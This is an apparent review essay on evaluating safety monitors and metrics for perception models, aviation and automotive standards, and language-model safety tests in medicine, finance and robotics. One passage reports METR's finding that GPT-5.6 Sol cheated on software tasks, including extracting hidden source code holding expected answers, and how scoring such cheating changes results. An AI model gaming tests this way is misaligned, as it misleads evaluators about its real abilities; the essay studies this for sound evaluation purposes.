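The second row replaces the first, and each later row adds to those above it. The monitor caught 42.5% of the misses in testing, but the argument uses only 30%, the lower bound at 99.99% confidence. The last row assumes that every wrong label hides a miss, because images that are hard for models are also hard for people. Label errors cancel the combined benefit of the monitor and the location check. If there were no runtime checks and no out-of-scope use, the same label errors would lower the limit from fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images to fewer than 64.

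Writing the argument down in this form shows which evidence has to be updated after a change. If the developers retrain the model, they have to measure the 30% again. If the company starts selling cars near the border, it has to recheck the 0.0005, even though the model is the same.

The format can also make weak evidence look stronger than it is. It combines expert estimates with test results in one formula, but the confidence intervals don't account for anything the experts overlooked. The paper asks for pessimistic estimates, which helps only if the experts know which way they might be wrong. Its figures are illustrative, and it leaves trials on real applications to future work. It also recommends arguing separately that the developers have reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Otherwise, if the target is easy to meet, developers could stop reducing risk as soon as they meet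 it.

### What standards and law require

The main documents on this subject all require developers to choose their own performance measures and limits and, in different ways, to justify them; none prescribes one set for every system. A fixed list would be easier to enforce, but it would have the same problem as general tests, since the same miss rate can be harmless in one system and deadly in another. Because developers can choose flattering measures, the assessor has to understand the application well enough to object.

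EASA's concept paper is the most detailed of the documents on machine learning. Applicants define the metrics for their component and the acceptable levels, which "generally depend on the use case". When the safety assessment requires a figure, the metrics must give a conservative estimate of how often each failure mode occurs. At first, EASA will not approve machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems, or any system that keeps learning during operation.

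The concept paper is guidance and not yet law. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue, which extends the guidance to advanced automation and more AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August 2026. The agency is developing formal rules separately. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period on that proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

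ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. Developers who follow it look for known and unknown hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They set and justify their own acceptance criteria and validation targets. The 3/n rule is one way to get from a criterion to a target. If an event may happen at most once per million kilometres, a test without any such event has to cover about three million representative kilometres.

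ISO/PAS 8800 applies this approach and the car industry's older functional-safety standard to AI components. It was still a proposal when the assurance-case paper appeared in 2022, and ISO published it in December 2024. It covers safety requirements, datasets, testing and monitoring in operation, and calls for an assurance argument that ties them together, but it leaves the metrics and limits to the developer. As a publicly available specification, it ranks below a full standard and has an initial life of three years, so ISO must decide on its future by the end of 2027.

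AMLAS, published by researchers at the University of York in 2021, is a free method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. It has no legal force of its own. SMIRK's developers used it to build their safety case. The method divides the work into six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, and provides a template argument for each. Developers have to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to justify any shortcomings. The assurance-case paper criticises this requirement because documenting a shortcoming, such as wrong labels, doesn't show how much it changes the estimated failure rate.

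Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law, but it is the least specific of the five. It requires high-risk AI systems to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and it requires providers to declare the levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It gives no values for these levels, but requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under other parts of the Act, providers must test against metrics and probability thresholds that they defined beforehand, and must explain in their technical documentation why the metrics suit the particular system.

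Article 15 doesn't apply directly to most cars and aircraft. The Act leaves these to their own safety legislation, and the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that legislation. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15.

The EU has also postponed the duties for the systems that Article 15 does cover. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of changes to the Act in June. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), the changes took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

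## How do published studies choose, justify and report their evaluations?

Standards leave developers to choose and justify their own measures, so their choices in practice matter a lot. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues gives the broadest view of published work on perception monitors. They submitted it in July 2022 and revised it in June 2024, so it mostly describes research from before 2024.

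### Test images and injected faults

Most studies of novel classes start from a few standard collections of labelled images: ImageNet, CIFAR and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. To test shifted conditions, most alter existing images by adding noise, blur or artificial weather. Ferreira and colleagues liken this to fault injection, in which engineers introduce faults to see how a system responds.

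Of the 28 studies they cite as examples in their account of test data, they describe only eight as using scenes from driving or drone flight. This fits their general description, although the examples are not a complete survey.

Altering pixels also leaves out a type of threat that the survey lists, in which the image is sharp and the classes are familiar but the objects look different from those in the training data. For example, a detector trained in summer may have to recognize pedestrians in winter coats, or a truck lying on its side. A fog filter can't turn a photograph of an upright truck into one of an overturned truck, so someone has to find or stage such scenes.

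### Eleven metrics for one decision

The survey lists eleven metrics for a monitor's decisions to accept or reject. Several depend on how many errors the test contains. The table shows the scores on two test sets for a hypothetical monitor that catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct outputs.

| Metric | Half of outputs wrong | 5% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
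| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) in the last row ranges from −1 for a monitor that is always wrong to 1 for a perfect one, with 0 for chance. The same monitor has F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.43 here, but a reader who saw those scores in separate papers might conclude that the first monitor was much better. A reader could calculate all the other rows from recall, the false positive rate and the share of errors, but not from AUROC alone, because it doesn't correspond to any particular threshold.

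When a model outputs a number, the evaluator also has to decide how large an error counts as a failure, because a prediction such as a steering angle is always slightly off. Two teams that set different limits would find different failures in the same data.

### How far studies get towards the whole system

According to the survey by Ferreira and colleagues, an evaluation should show that the system never reaches a dangerous state, that it stays available, and that the monitor runs within the system's time and hardware limits. Tests on separate images can't show that the system never reaches a dangerous state. The survey's discussion of system-level evaluation describes only five papers on monitors: two by one group on simulated driving, two by the survey's own team, and one on a taxiing aircraft. The aircraft paper reported that the monitors prevented every case in its test data in which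 the neural network would have steered off the runway.

Few studies measure system-level outcomes, partly because most don't specify what the vehicle does after the monitor raises an alert. Without a specified reaction, there is no system-level outcome to measure. The survey also calls the effect of perception errors on the safety of a whole system an "unsolved problem".

The same pattern appears outside research on monitors. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) examined papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. They found that researchers relied on a handful of evaluation methods, which implicitly treat different kinds of failure as equivalent and assume that a model can be judged apart from its context. These simplifications may be reasonable in a research paper about a new algorithm, but they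 become a problem when someone treats the score as evidence about a car that uses the model.

### What engineers find hard to specify

Engineers in industry have an application in mind, but they often lack criteria for turning it into a test. For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop machine learning for critical systems, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. Eight worked at five companies, and two were academics who had also worked in industry. The team sorted the interviewees' difficulties into 17 challenges in six groups.

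Many of the complaints concerned data. Four interviewees described a lack of guidelines for selecting it, which the researchers partly attribute to poorly documented company habits. Six said that requirements for variety or completeness were missing. A requirement might call for images with a road in them without saying what kind of road, or for "varying weather" without giving proportions. One engineer asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" These complaints were about training data, but a team that can't answer that question also has no basis for calling its test data complete.

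One of the 17 challenges identified in the interviews is that the operational design domain (ODD) depends on whatever data are available. In theory, engineers define the ODD first and then collect data to match it.

Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics and limits for monitors. They knew that a model's confidence mattered but didn't know which confidence score would ensure a correct classification. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating confidence to clearly defined performance metrics before using it in a monitor. Supplier secrecy makes this harder. One interviewee's company bought its neural network from a supplier that would not disclose the details, so the engineers couldn't tell whether a fault came from classification, planning or execution. Such a company may be unable to report some details an outside reader would need.

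Ten interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. The researchers also had to rely on company contacts to suggest interviewees. Five interviewees complained that the safety standards their companies used gave too little guidance on machine learning. Some of that criticism may now be out of date, because ISO/PAS 8800 came out only in December 2024.

### A driving monitor that learns readable rules

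Two recent studies use Safety Gain (SG), Residual Hazard (RH) and Availability Cost (AC), which were designed with applications in mind. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* justifies using them on the grounds that accuracy, precision and recall treat every mistake as equally hazardous, while SG, RH and AC can distinguish between more and less hazardous mistakes.

The study's monitor learns rules that link driving conditions to an object detector's errors. For example, it learned that the detector is unreliable on city streets on clear nights when the image has a certain low brightness and contrast. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning a scene can match a rule to varying degrees. People can read the rules, and the team used them to write an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes the conditions in which the detector did badly.

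The study bases its definition of a hazard on a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The vehicle's tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The benchmark, however, counts a single miss in the region ahead as hazardous. The team explains how it arrived at the figure of 14 misses but doesn't use it in the scores.

In these results, Safety Gain plus Residual Hazard differs between monitors that watch the same detector, which is the inconsistency described earlier. The most likely explanation is that the team divided similar counts by different totals. The validation set has 2,626 images, but the team says it kept only the 87% inside the ODD, which would be about 2,291. The published scores of two trained monitors correspond to whole numbers of images only when multiplied by 2,626, while those of the other two fit 2,291. With these divisors,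 all four monitors faced the same 1,088 errors. The table gives the reconstructed counts, and its last two columns come from the comparison that considers only hazardous misses.

| Monitor | Errors caught, of 1,088 | Hazardous errors caught, of 13 | Needless rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 423 | 5 | 895 |
| Decision tree | 508 | 3 | 1,039 |
| Neural network | 75 | 11 | 1,761 |
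| Fuzzy rules | 46 | 0 | 84 |

The fuzzy monitor had the lowest Safety Gain in both comparisons, although the abstract claims that it increased safety more than the others while maintaining availability. Its advantage is that it rarely rejects anything, but a monitor that never raised an alert would reject even less. The second comparison depends on only 13 hazardous images, and rejecting 84 images at random would have caught fewer than one of them on average. The zero result in that comparison is therefore weak evidence against the monitor and no evidence in its favour.

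The team attributes the low Safety Gain to the choice of ODD, in which the detector is already reliable, leaving little to gain. That could explain the second comparison, but in the first, more than 40% of the images contained an error, so there were many errors to catch.

Other assumptions are easy to find but have little support. The monitor takes the weather and road type from the dataset's labels, but a real car would need another source. The accompanying safety case assumes that a stopped car appears every 500 metres, for which it gives no source, and that every hazardous miss causes a crash. The result is a deliberately pessimistic bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour at ten frames per second. The paper leaves it to a safety expert to decide what is acceptable.

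### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues explain more of their choices. They divided the training and validation images by runway, because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies of the validation images in the training set. They left out the real footage in the test set because they had trained the detector only on synthetic images. Their ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but their monitor checks only the approach cone, because the dataset has no weather information. They also published their code.

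These explanations let a reader see that the results apply to synthetic images of 79 runways and don't show how the detector or monitors would perform on images from a real camera.

The team removed images outside the cone from the training data but kept them in the test set. The detector's initial hazard of 0.202 therefore includes images it was not meant to handle. This matters little, because the error rate calculated from the published scores was 19.6% inside the cone and 22.4% outside it.

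The detector's recall is harder to reconcile with the initial hazard. Every test image contains exactly one runway, so a recall of 0.781 means the detector missed the runway in 21.9% of the images. An image counts as wrong if its runway is missed, so the initial hazard should be at least 0.219. The two figures probably come from different detector settings, but a reader can't tell which setting the monitors were tested with.

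The paper gives no margins of error. If the 2,212 images were independent, the 95% margin on the initial hazard would be about 1.7 percentage points. But the team reports that images of the same runway are very alike. If the detector either succeeded or failed on all the images of a runway, the effective sample size would be 79 and the margin about 9 points. The actual margin is between these two figures. The three monitors' individual Safety Gains range from 0.040 to 0.046, a difference of about 13 images, which is too small to rank them on safety.

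Together, the monitors removed 48% of the errors at an Availability Cost of 0.311. They rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have removed 41% of the errors. This advantage over chance would be about 3.5 standard errors if the images were independent, but images from the same runway are similar, which makes the advantage less certain.

The study concerns one application, but its scoring uses little that is specific to landing. It counts an image with a false second runway the same as one in which the detector missed the real runway, and an error three nautical miles out the same as one just before touchdown. The team did not simulate a landing, so an Availability Cost of 0.311 could mean many gaps of a fraction of a second or a few approaches with no guidance. Dario and colleagues call the current availability insufficient for deployment, which seems right,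 but they don't say what level would be enough, and they say a proper analysis of availability costs was outside the paper's scope.

Both studies show that using SG, RH and AC doesn't by itself make an evaluation application-specific. The formulas can be computed from simple error counts as well as from simulated accidents, and error counts are much easier to obtain.

### The case for standard tests

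Developers who design their own tests can, even without being dishonest, choose ones that make their product look good. If a developer compares two equally good monitors on five independent tests, the chance that their favourite wins at least one is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%, and they can usually find a plausible reason to consider that test the most relevant. Tailored tests also make products hard to compare. If one company reports the share of accidents avoided on rural roads and another reports rejected landing zones, a regulator can't tell which monitor works better.

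*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence of the problem. It tested three monitors, each of which had performed best in its original paper's comparisons. Under shared conditions, the three showed no statistically significant difference, and many of their scores were close to chance. The FD-Shifts benchmark had a similar outcome on a larger scale.

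The 2021 framework adapts a method that engineers use to test systems by injecting faults. It works in four steps:

1. It mixes familiar images with unfamiliar ones of a single kind, such as novel classes, noise or adversarial attacks.
2. It sends the images one at a time to the classifier and its monitor. An alert cancels the classifier's answer.
3. It scores the monitor twice, first on whether it recognised unfamiliar images and then on whether cancelling or accepting the answer was right.
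4. It records the time and memory that the monitor needed.

Scoring each decision twice is the most useful part of the design, because it separates recognising unfamiliar images from catching the classifier's errors.

The study also measured processing time, which most of the evaluations described so far leave out. Monitoring took about 96% of the total. One monitor, which tries to rebuild each image and rejects it if the result is poor, needed 0.22 seconds per image, too slow for a camera that records ten frames per second. This monitor also needed 98.9 MB of memory, compared with 3.8 MB for the classifier.

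The team generated 79 test sets from three collections: CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Belgian traffic signs. The Belgian signs served only as the unfamiliar images in one test set. The image-rebuilding monitor's MCC scores for recognising altered images depended heavily on the collection.

| Alteration | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Heavy fog | 0.47 | −0.28 |

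The CIFAR-10 result would badly mislead someone choosing a monitor for traffic signs in fog. The paper's summary is that the monitors are no more accurate than a random one, but the values show that this isn't true of every test. A standard test puts all monitors under the same conditions, but those conditions may not resemble the ones in which a particular monitor will work.

The benchmark also has reporting problems. In the test that mixes German signs with CIFAR-10 images, every monitor should have faced the same proportion of unfamiliar images, but the published precision, recall and false-alarm figures imply about 80% for two monitors and 17% for the third. For the third monitor, Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest confidence it had given to any training image. That rule should reject very few familiar images, yet in one test the monitor rejected 99% of the familiar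 signs. This suggests a fault in the threshold or the set-up more than a weakness of the method. The classifier is also small, with about 100,000 parameters, which limits what the results imply for modern detectors.

Even so, the published tables are detailed enough to reveal these problems, which supports using shared formats. The survey's later proposal for a benchmark with several autonomous systems would also address the main weakness of the 2021 version, in which no vehicle depends on the classifier. Someone would still have to decide how bad each mistake is in each system.

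A developer can run a shared test to show that a monitor isn't obviously weak, and then a tailored test whose data, weights and thresholds were fixed before anyone saw the results. Fixing them in advance removes most of the opportunity to pick a flattering test, though the developer can still choose an easy one from the start.

### A standard way to choose the measure

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), written by an international group of specialists, offers a different remedy for medical imaging. Its framework standardises how people choose a metric without prescribing one. Users first fill in a "problem fingerprint", a structured description of their task that includes what matters in the application and the properties of the data and the model's output. The framework then guides them to suitable metrics and warns of known pitfalls. It covers classifying whole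 images, detecting objects and marking their outlines.

Object size is one of the properties in the fingerprint, and it affects whether a runway detection counts as correct. If a detector places its box two pixels too far to one side, the overlap score is 0.96 for a runway that fills 100 by 100 pixels, but 0.67 for a distant one that fills 10 by 10. The second score is below the limit of 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose, so the same shift counts as an error only for the distant runway. That may be right if the position estimate is more sensitive to pixel errors at a distance, but the evaluator should make that choice deliberately.

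For monitors, such a questionnaire would need further questions, including what the vehicle does after an alert and whether a needless alert can hurt someone. It would also not establish whether the test data are representative. Its advantage is that two teams with similar systems should choose similar measures, and a team that departs from the recommendation has to explain why.

### What a report has to state

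Readers can't judge an evaluation, whether standard or tailored, without knowing its assumptions. The table lists the minimum information they need and what the two recent studies provide.

| Item | What the reader needs | Fuzzy driving monitor | Runway monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact network, its training, and any change since the test | Public pre-trained YOLOv5x6 | YOLOv5-n, trained for 20 more epochs; code public |
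| Operating domain | The limits, and how many test items lie inside them | Limits given; the scores seem to mix two totals | Four conditions given, but the monitor checks only the approach cone |
| Source of test data | Where the data come from, what is missing, and which items are near-copies | 2,626 labelled driving images | 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways; real footage left out, with a reason |
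| Harm weights | The cost of each error and false alarm, with its link to the hazard analysis | All misses equal, then only those in the region ahead | Every wrong image equal |
| Threshold rule | How the evaluator chose the threshold, and on which data | No rule for turning the fuzzy output into an alert | Detector threshold chosen by F1; 1% cut-off for image statistics given only as an example |
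| Reaction to an alert | What the system does next, and for how long | Mentions handing over to the driver but doesn't model it | Discards the image; effect on the landing not modelled |
| Uncertainty | The number of independent trials and severe errors, with margins of error | None for the monitor scores; 13 hazardous images | None |

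## Do general tests suffice for language models in safety-critical work?

Unlike a runway detector, a general-purpose language model has no single operational design domain (ODD) that a report can state. The same model may summarise a patient's record and draft a note to investors, for users its developer does not know. Without a defined domain, evaluators cannot count how many test items fall inside it or weight the conditions by how often they occur. They also cannot do a hazard analysis until someone decides who will act on the model's answers.

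The outputs also differ. An evaluator can measure how much a predicted box overlaps the true one, but two good medical answers may share few words, and an answer can be dangerous because of what it leaves out, even if every sentence in it is true. People can't read thousands of long answers for every new model, so evaluators often use another language model to score them.

### What a model could do and whether a system is safe

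Asking whether a language model is safe can mean asking what harm anyone could do with it. If a model can help design a biological weapon, the danger is the same whether its developer sells it as a hospital assistant or a chatbot. A test for this danger should look for the most the model can do, regardless of application.

Whether a system that contains the model is safe in a clinic or a control room depends on the task, the users and what happens after a wrong answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that an assessment that ignores the application can identify hazards, but only one that includes it can quantify risk, because risk depends on how likely an event is and how much harm it does. A model's tendency to repeat false information is a hazard in any application, but how often a false figure reaches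 a client, and how much it costs them, depends on the firm.

A good result on a general test is little evidence that a model will do well on an application-specific test, and vice versa. For example, a model too weak to help build a weapon can still recommend the wrong dose of a drug.

### Three results for one model

Even a test that rightly ignores the application depends on assumptions about scoring. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

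GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The test result depends on how the evaluator treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
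|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well without cheating on those four tasks as it did on the other six. When METR discarded such attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. According to the technology news site The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

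METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

Whether finding a hidden answer should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. If the purpose is to learn what the model could do in the wrong hands, finding the answer is a sign of skill, and counting it as a failure could make the model look less capable than it is. But if the model is meant to schedule work crews at a nuclear site, a schedule produced by breaking the rules is a failure at best, and may be worse than no schedule.

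### A language model as the judge

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* that "generic performance benchmarks carry no weight in most safety critical contexts", because the severity of an error depends on where it occurs as well as on its type.

Leaving an old prescription out of a summary of a patient's record may not matter for most drugs, but for bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, it could kill the patient. Patients who have had bleomycin, even years earlier, can suffer severe and often fatal lung damage from the high oxygen levels that are routine under general anaesthetic. The usual automatic scores compare a text's wording with that of a reference text, so they can't distinguish this omission from a less dangerous one.

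Clegg and colleagues built a demonstration of how a language model might check such a summary:

1. One language-model agent plays the anaesthetist and writes a list of risks from the patient's record and the planned operation.
2. Other agents play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own lists.
3. A judge, also a language model, compares the anaesthetist's list with each specialist's and gives a score from 0 to 100.
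4. If the anaesthetist has missed a critical safety rule, the score can't exceed 69 and a person reviews the case.

The score is a weighted average. Coverage of the specialist's risks counts for 30%, critical items for 30%, correctness and specificity for 20%, and the order of priorities and the recommended actions for 10% each. One major miss limits the mark for critical items to 0.4. If everything else earned full marks, the total would be

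0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82

A score of 82 falls in the "medium" band, so the average alone would make a potentially fatal omission look tolerable. The separate limit of 69 prevents this, but only if the specialist notices the problem. If both agents overlook the bleomycin, their lists agree and the score can be perfect. Agents that run on the same model may well overlook the same things.

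The calculation is also hard to trust. Clegg and colleagues describe coverage as a Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. The language model's stated formula divides the number of shared items by the number on the specialist's list alone. If the specialist lists ten risks, the anaesthetist lists fifteen, and eight match, the Jaccard index is 8/17, or 0.47, while the other formula gives 0.8. The judge's instructions didn't specify either calculation.

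This supports the team's proposal that developers should combine several measures and give a reason for each weight, define severity by context, and send a case to a person when the evaluators disagree too much. They should also write out every formula and calculate it with ordinary program code, so that a safety assessor can trace the result. Clegg and colleagues are wary of soft criteria such as "factually supported", because nobody can say how the judge turns them into a number.

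The demonstration deliberately includes no error rates, so it can't show how many dangerous omissions such a judge would catch. The claim about general benchmarks is also an argument, not a finding, and it seems a little too strong. A good general score is weak evidence that a model is safe in an operating theatre, but a very bad score is a fair reason not to use it there.

### Medical advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), the largest medical comparison here, shows how a specialised test can be built and how well a general model can score it. The researchers started with written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They turned these into 100 cases and added 1,000 variants with details that shouldn't change the advice. Across the cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a particular test. Three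 doctors rated every action on whether it was appropriate and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it.

A general-purpose language model then matched each system's advice to the list. On 1,410 labels, its agreement with doctors was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The doctors' agreement with one another was 0.784, so the model did at least as well as a human expert at this task.

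Language models do much worse as judges when they must make up their own scale. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different models' absolute scores agreed at only about 0.042, barely above chance, although each model was consistent with itself. This figure and the one from NOHARM use different statistics and data, so the gap between them isn't a precise measurement. A likely reason for the gap is that doctors in NOHARM had already decided what mattered in each case, so the judge only had to recognise it.

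The team tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained advice that could lead to severe harm. Recommending nothing would have scored 37% on the same measure. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

General tests of medical knowledge would not have revealed this spread. Wu and colleagues note that current models have reached the top of those tests, and a test that nearly every model passes can't distinguish a system that makes a severe error in 3% of cases from one that does so in 25%. A multiple-choice exam also lists the right answer among the options, so it can't show whether the model would have produced that answer without seeing it.

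The clinical tools as a group did better than the four best general models with all three prompts the team used. Asking for a complete answer improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the clinical tools' developers had already tuned their instructions. An evaluator who tried only one prompt would therefore have misjudged the size of the gap. General models also improved when a strong model from another company reviewed their drafts.

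NOHARM has its own debatable assumptions. It weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. The team chose these weights because nearby ones gave similar rankings, not because a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one, so the score doesn't measure the amount of harm. The judge was also strict, and often counted an action as omitted if the advice implied it without stating it. An omission doesn't hurt the patient if the doctor would have thought of the action anyway.

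Whether the doctor does think of it depends on both the doctor and the model. In a randomised study, 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases, two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the doctors still scored lower than many AI systems working on their own. They often left out good recommendations that the assistant had given them. A hospital therefore can't infer the safety of its doctors' decisions from the model's score alone, just as a carmaker can't infer the accident rate from the detector's score.

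The benchmark is specific to a field of work but not to an application. Its cases are puzzling but mostly not urgent, and Wu and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for hospital wards or straightforward primary care visits.

### Content filters in finance

Many companies use a *content filter* with a language model. The filter is a separate model that acts as a monitor: it reads requests or answers and blocks the unsafe ones. Most filters come with a general list of dangers, such as violence and hate speech.

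Gehrmann and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg tested four such filters on requests to a financial system. Testers wrote 10,400 requests, many of them attempts to provoke a violation, and trained annotators labelled 5,898 as unsafe under a finance-specific list of risks. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business queries that no filter should block. The team ran each filter with its default instructions and again with instructions that described the financial risks.

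| Filter | Unsafe requests caught, default | Ordinary queries blocked, default | Unsafe requests caught, finance instructions | Ordinary queries blocked, finance instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0% | 35% | 32.8% |

Giving the filters information about finance hardly helped, except with ShieldGemma, which then blocked a third of normal business requests. Almost all of them let through "Should I buy SPY today?", which is harmless for most chatbots to answer but may lead a broker's system to give regulated advice. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that a general filter could also flag a question about a company's record on child labour, which an analyst may have good reason to ask.

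Part of the failure was expected, because nobody had trained these filters on financial misconduct. But they also did badly on offensive or embarrassing content, a category they were supposed to detect. Their developers had reported F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama Guard 3, 0.83 for ShieldGemma and 0.76 for AEGIS. On this category in the financial data, the scores were 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58, which reverses the ranking. The drop is better evidence than the reversal, because three filters would reverse order by chance one time in six and each developer had used a different test set. The study didn't include a filter built for finance, so it can't show how much better one would be.

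Some general filters do well in finance. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters in eight fields. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from published policies, had language models write examples that broke each rule, and then made safe counterparts on the same topics. In finance, F1 scores ran from 0 to 90.4 out of 100. The best filter there, the smaller version of IBM's Granite Guardian, caught 86% of the unsafe examples, but its F1 score for computer code was 63.8. Kang and colleagues suspect that its training focused on regulated business content, which would make it less general than its name suggests.

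If half of the examples are unsafe, a filter that blocks everything gets an F1 score of 66.7. Only six of the 19 filters beat that baseline in finance.

Both studies tested several of the same filters and got very different results. Llama Guard 3 caught 45% to 49% of the unsafe finance examples in POLY-GUARD, depending on its size, but 22% of the unsafe requests in Bloomberg's data. AEGIS caught 32% or 61% in POLY-GUARD, depending on the version, and 17% in Bloomberg's data. Both tests are about finance, but a language model wrote POLY-GUARD's violations from explicit rules, while people typed Bloomberg's requests into a working system. A bank therefore can't assume that a filter with a good score on "finance" will suit its own product.

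A filter's usefulness also depends on how rare unsafe requests are. Granite Guardian's scores imply that it blocked about 4.3% of the safe finance examples, again assuming equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. If one request in 1,000 at a bank is unsafe, 100,000 requests include 100 unsafe ones. The filter would catch 86 of them and block about 4,300 safe requests, or 50 for each unsafe request caught. The best general filter in the test could therefore still be unusable at the bank, unless blocking safe requests does very little harm there.

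### Robots that follow instructions

Language models also control machines. The one that moved the robot arm in the experiments on the cost of resets is a *vision-language-action model*. In their survey of the field, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, list three basic measures:

- *Safety violation rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot takes at least one forbidden action.
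- *Rejection rate* is the share of hazardous instructions that the robot refuses.
- *Task success rate* is the share of tasks it completes.

Unlike Safety Gain and Availability Cost, which measure the difference a monitor makes, these metrics describe the whole robot. No single metric is enough, because a robot that refuses every instruction has a perfect rejection rate and no violations but is useless. Li and colleagues report that greater safety awareness often comes with lower task success, and recommend plotting the two together.

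The opposite failure, accepting hazardous instructions, is currently more common. In one benchmark of 750 household tasks, the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of the plainly hazardous instructions. Low violation rates can also mislead, because a robot that can't complete most tasks has few chances to cause harm. In another benchmark, seven models completed an average of 12.4% of attempts at the easiest of four tasks and 0.5% at the hardest.

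A plot of safety against success shows the options without choosing between them. Suppose robot A completes 80% of its tasks and commits a violation in 10% of attempts, while robot B completes 50% and commits a violation in 4%. The survey describes a benchmark for delivery robots that puts both on one scale:

net value = revenue from completed tasks − sum of (weight × cost) for each kind of harm or loss

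If a completed task adds 1 and a violation subtracts c, robot A is worth 0.8 − 0.1c per attempt and robot B is worth 0.5 − 0.04c, which are equal at c = 5. In a warehouse where a typical violation is a dropped parcel and c is 2, robot A is the better choice. In a care home where a violation could be a broken hip, c is far above 12.5, and both robots are worse than no robot.

With a single total, enough deliveries can offset an injury. Li and colleagues also stress that the same misunderstood instruction can have very different consequences in a vehicle, a home, a factory and a hospital. For factories, they conclude that a model of this kind can't have unrestricted control and must work with certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops.
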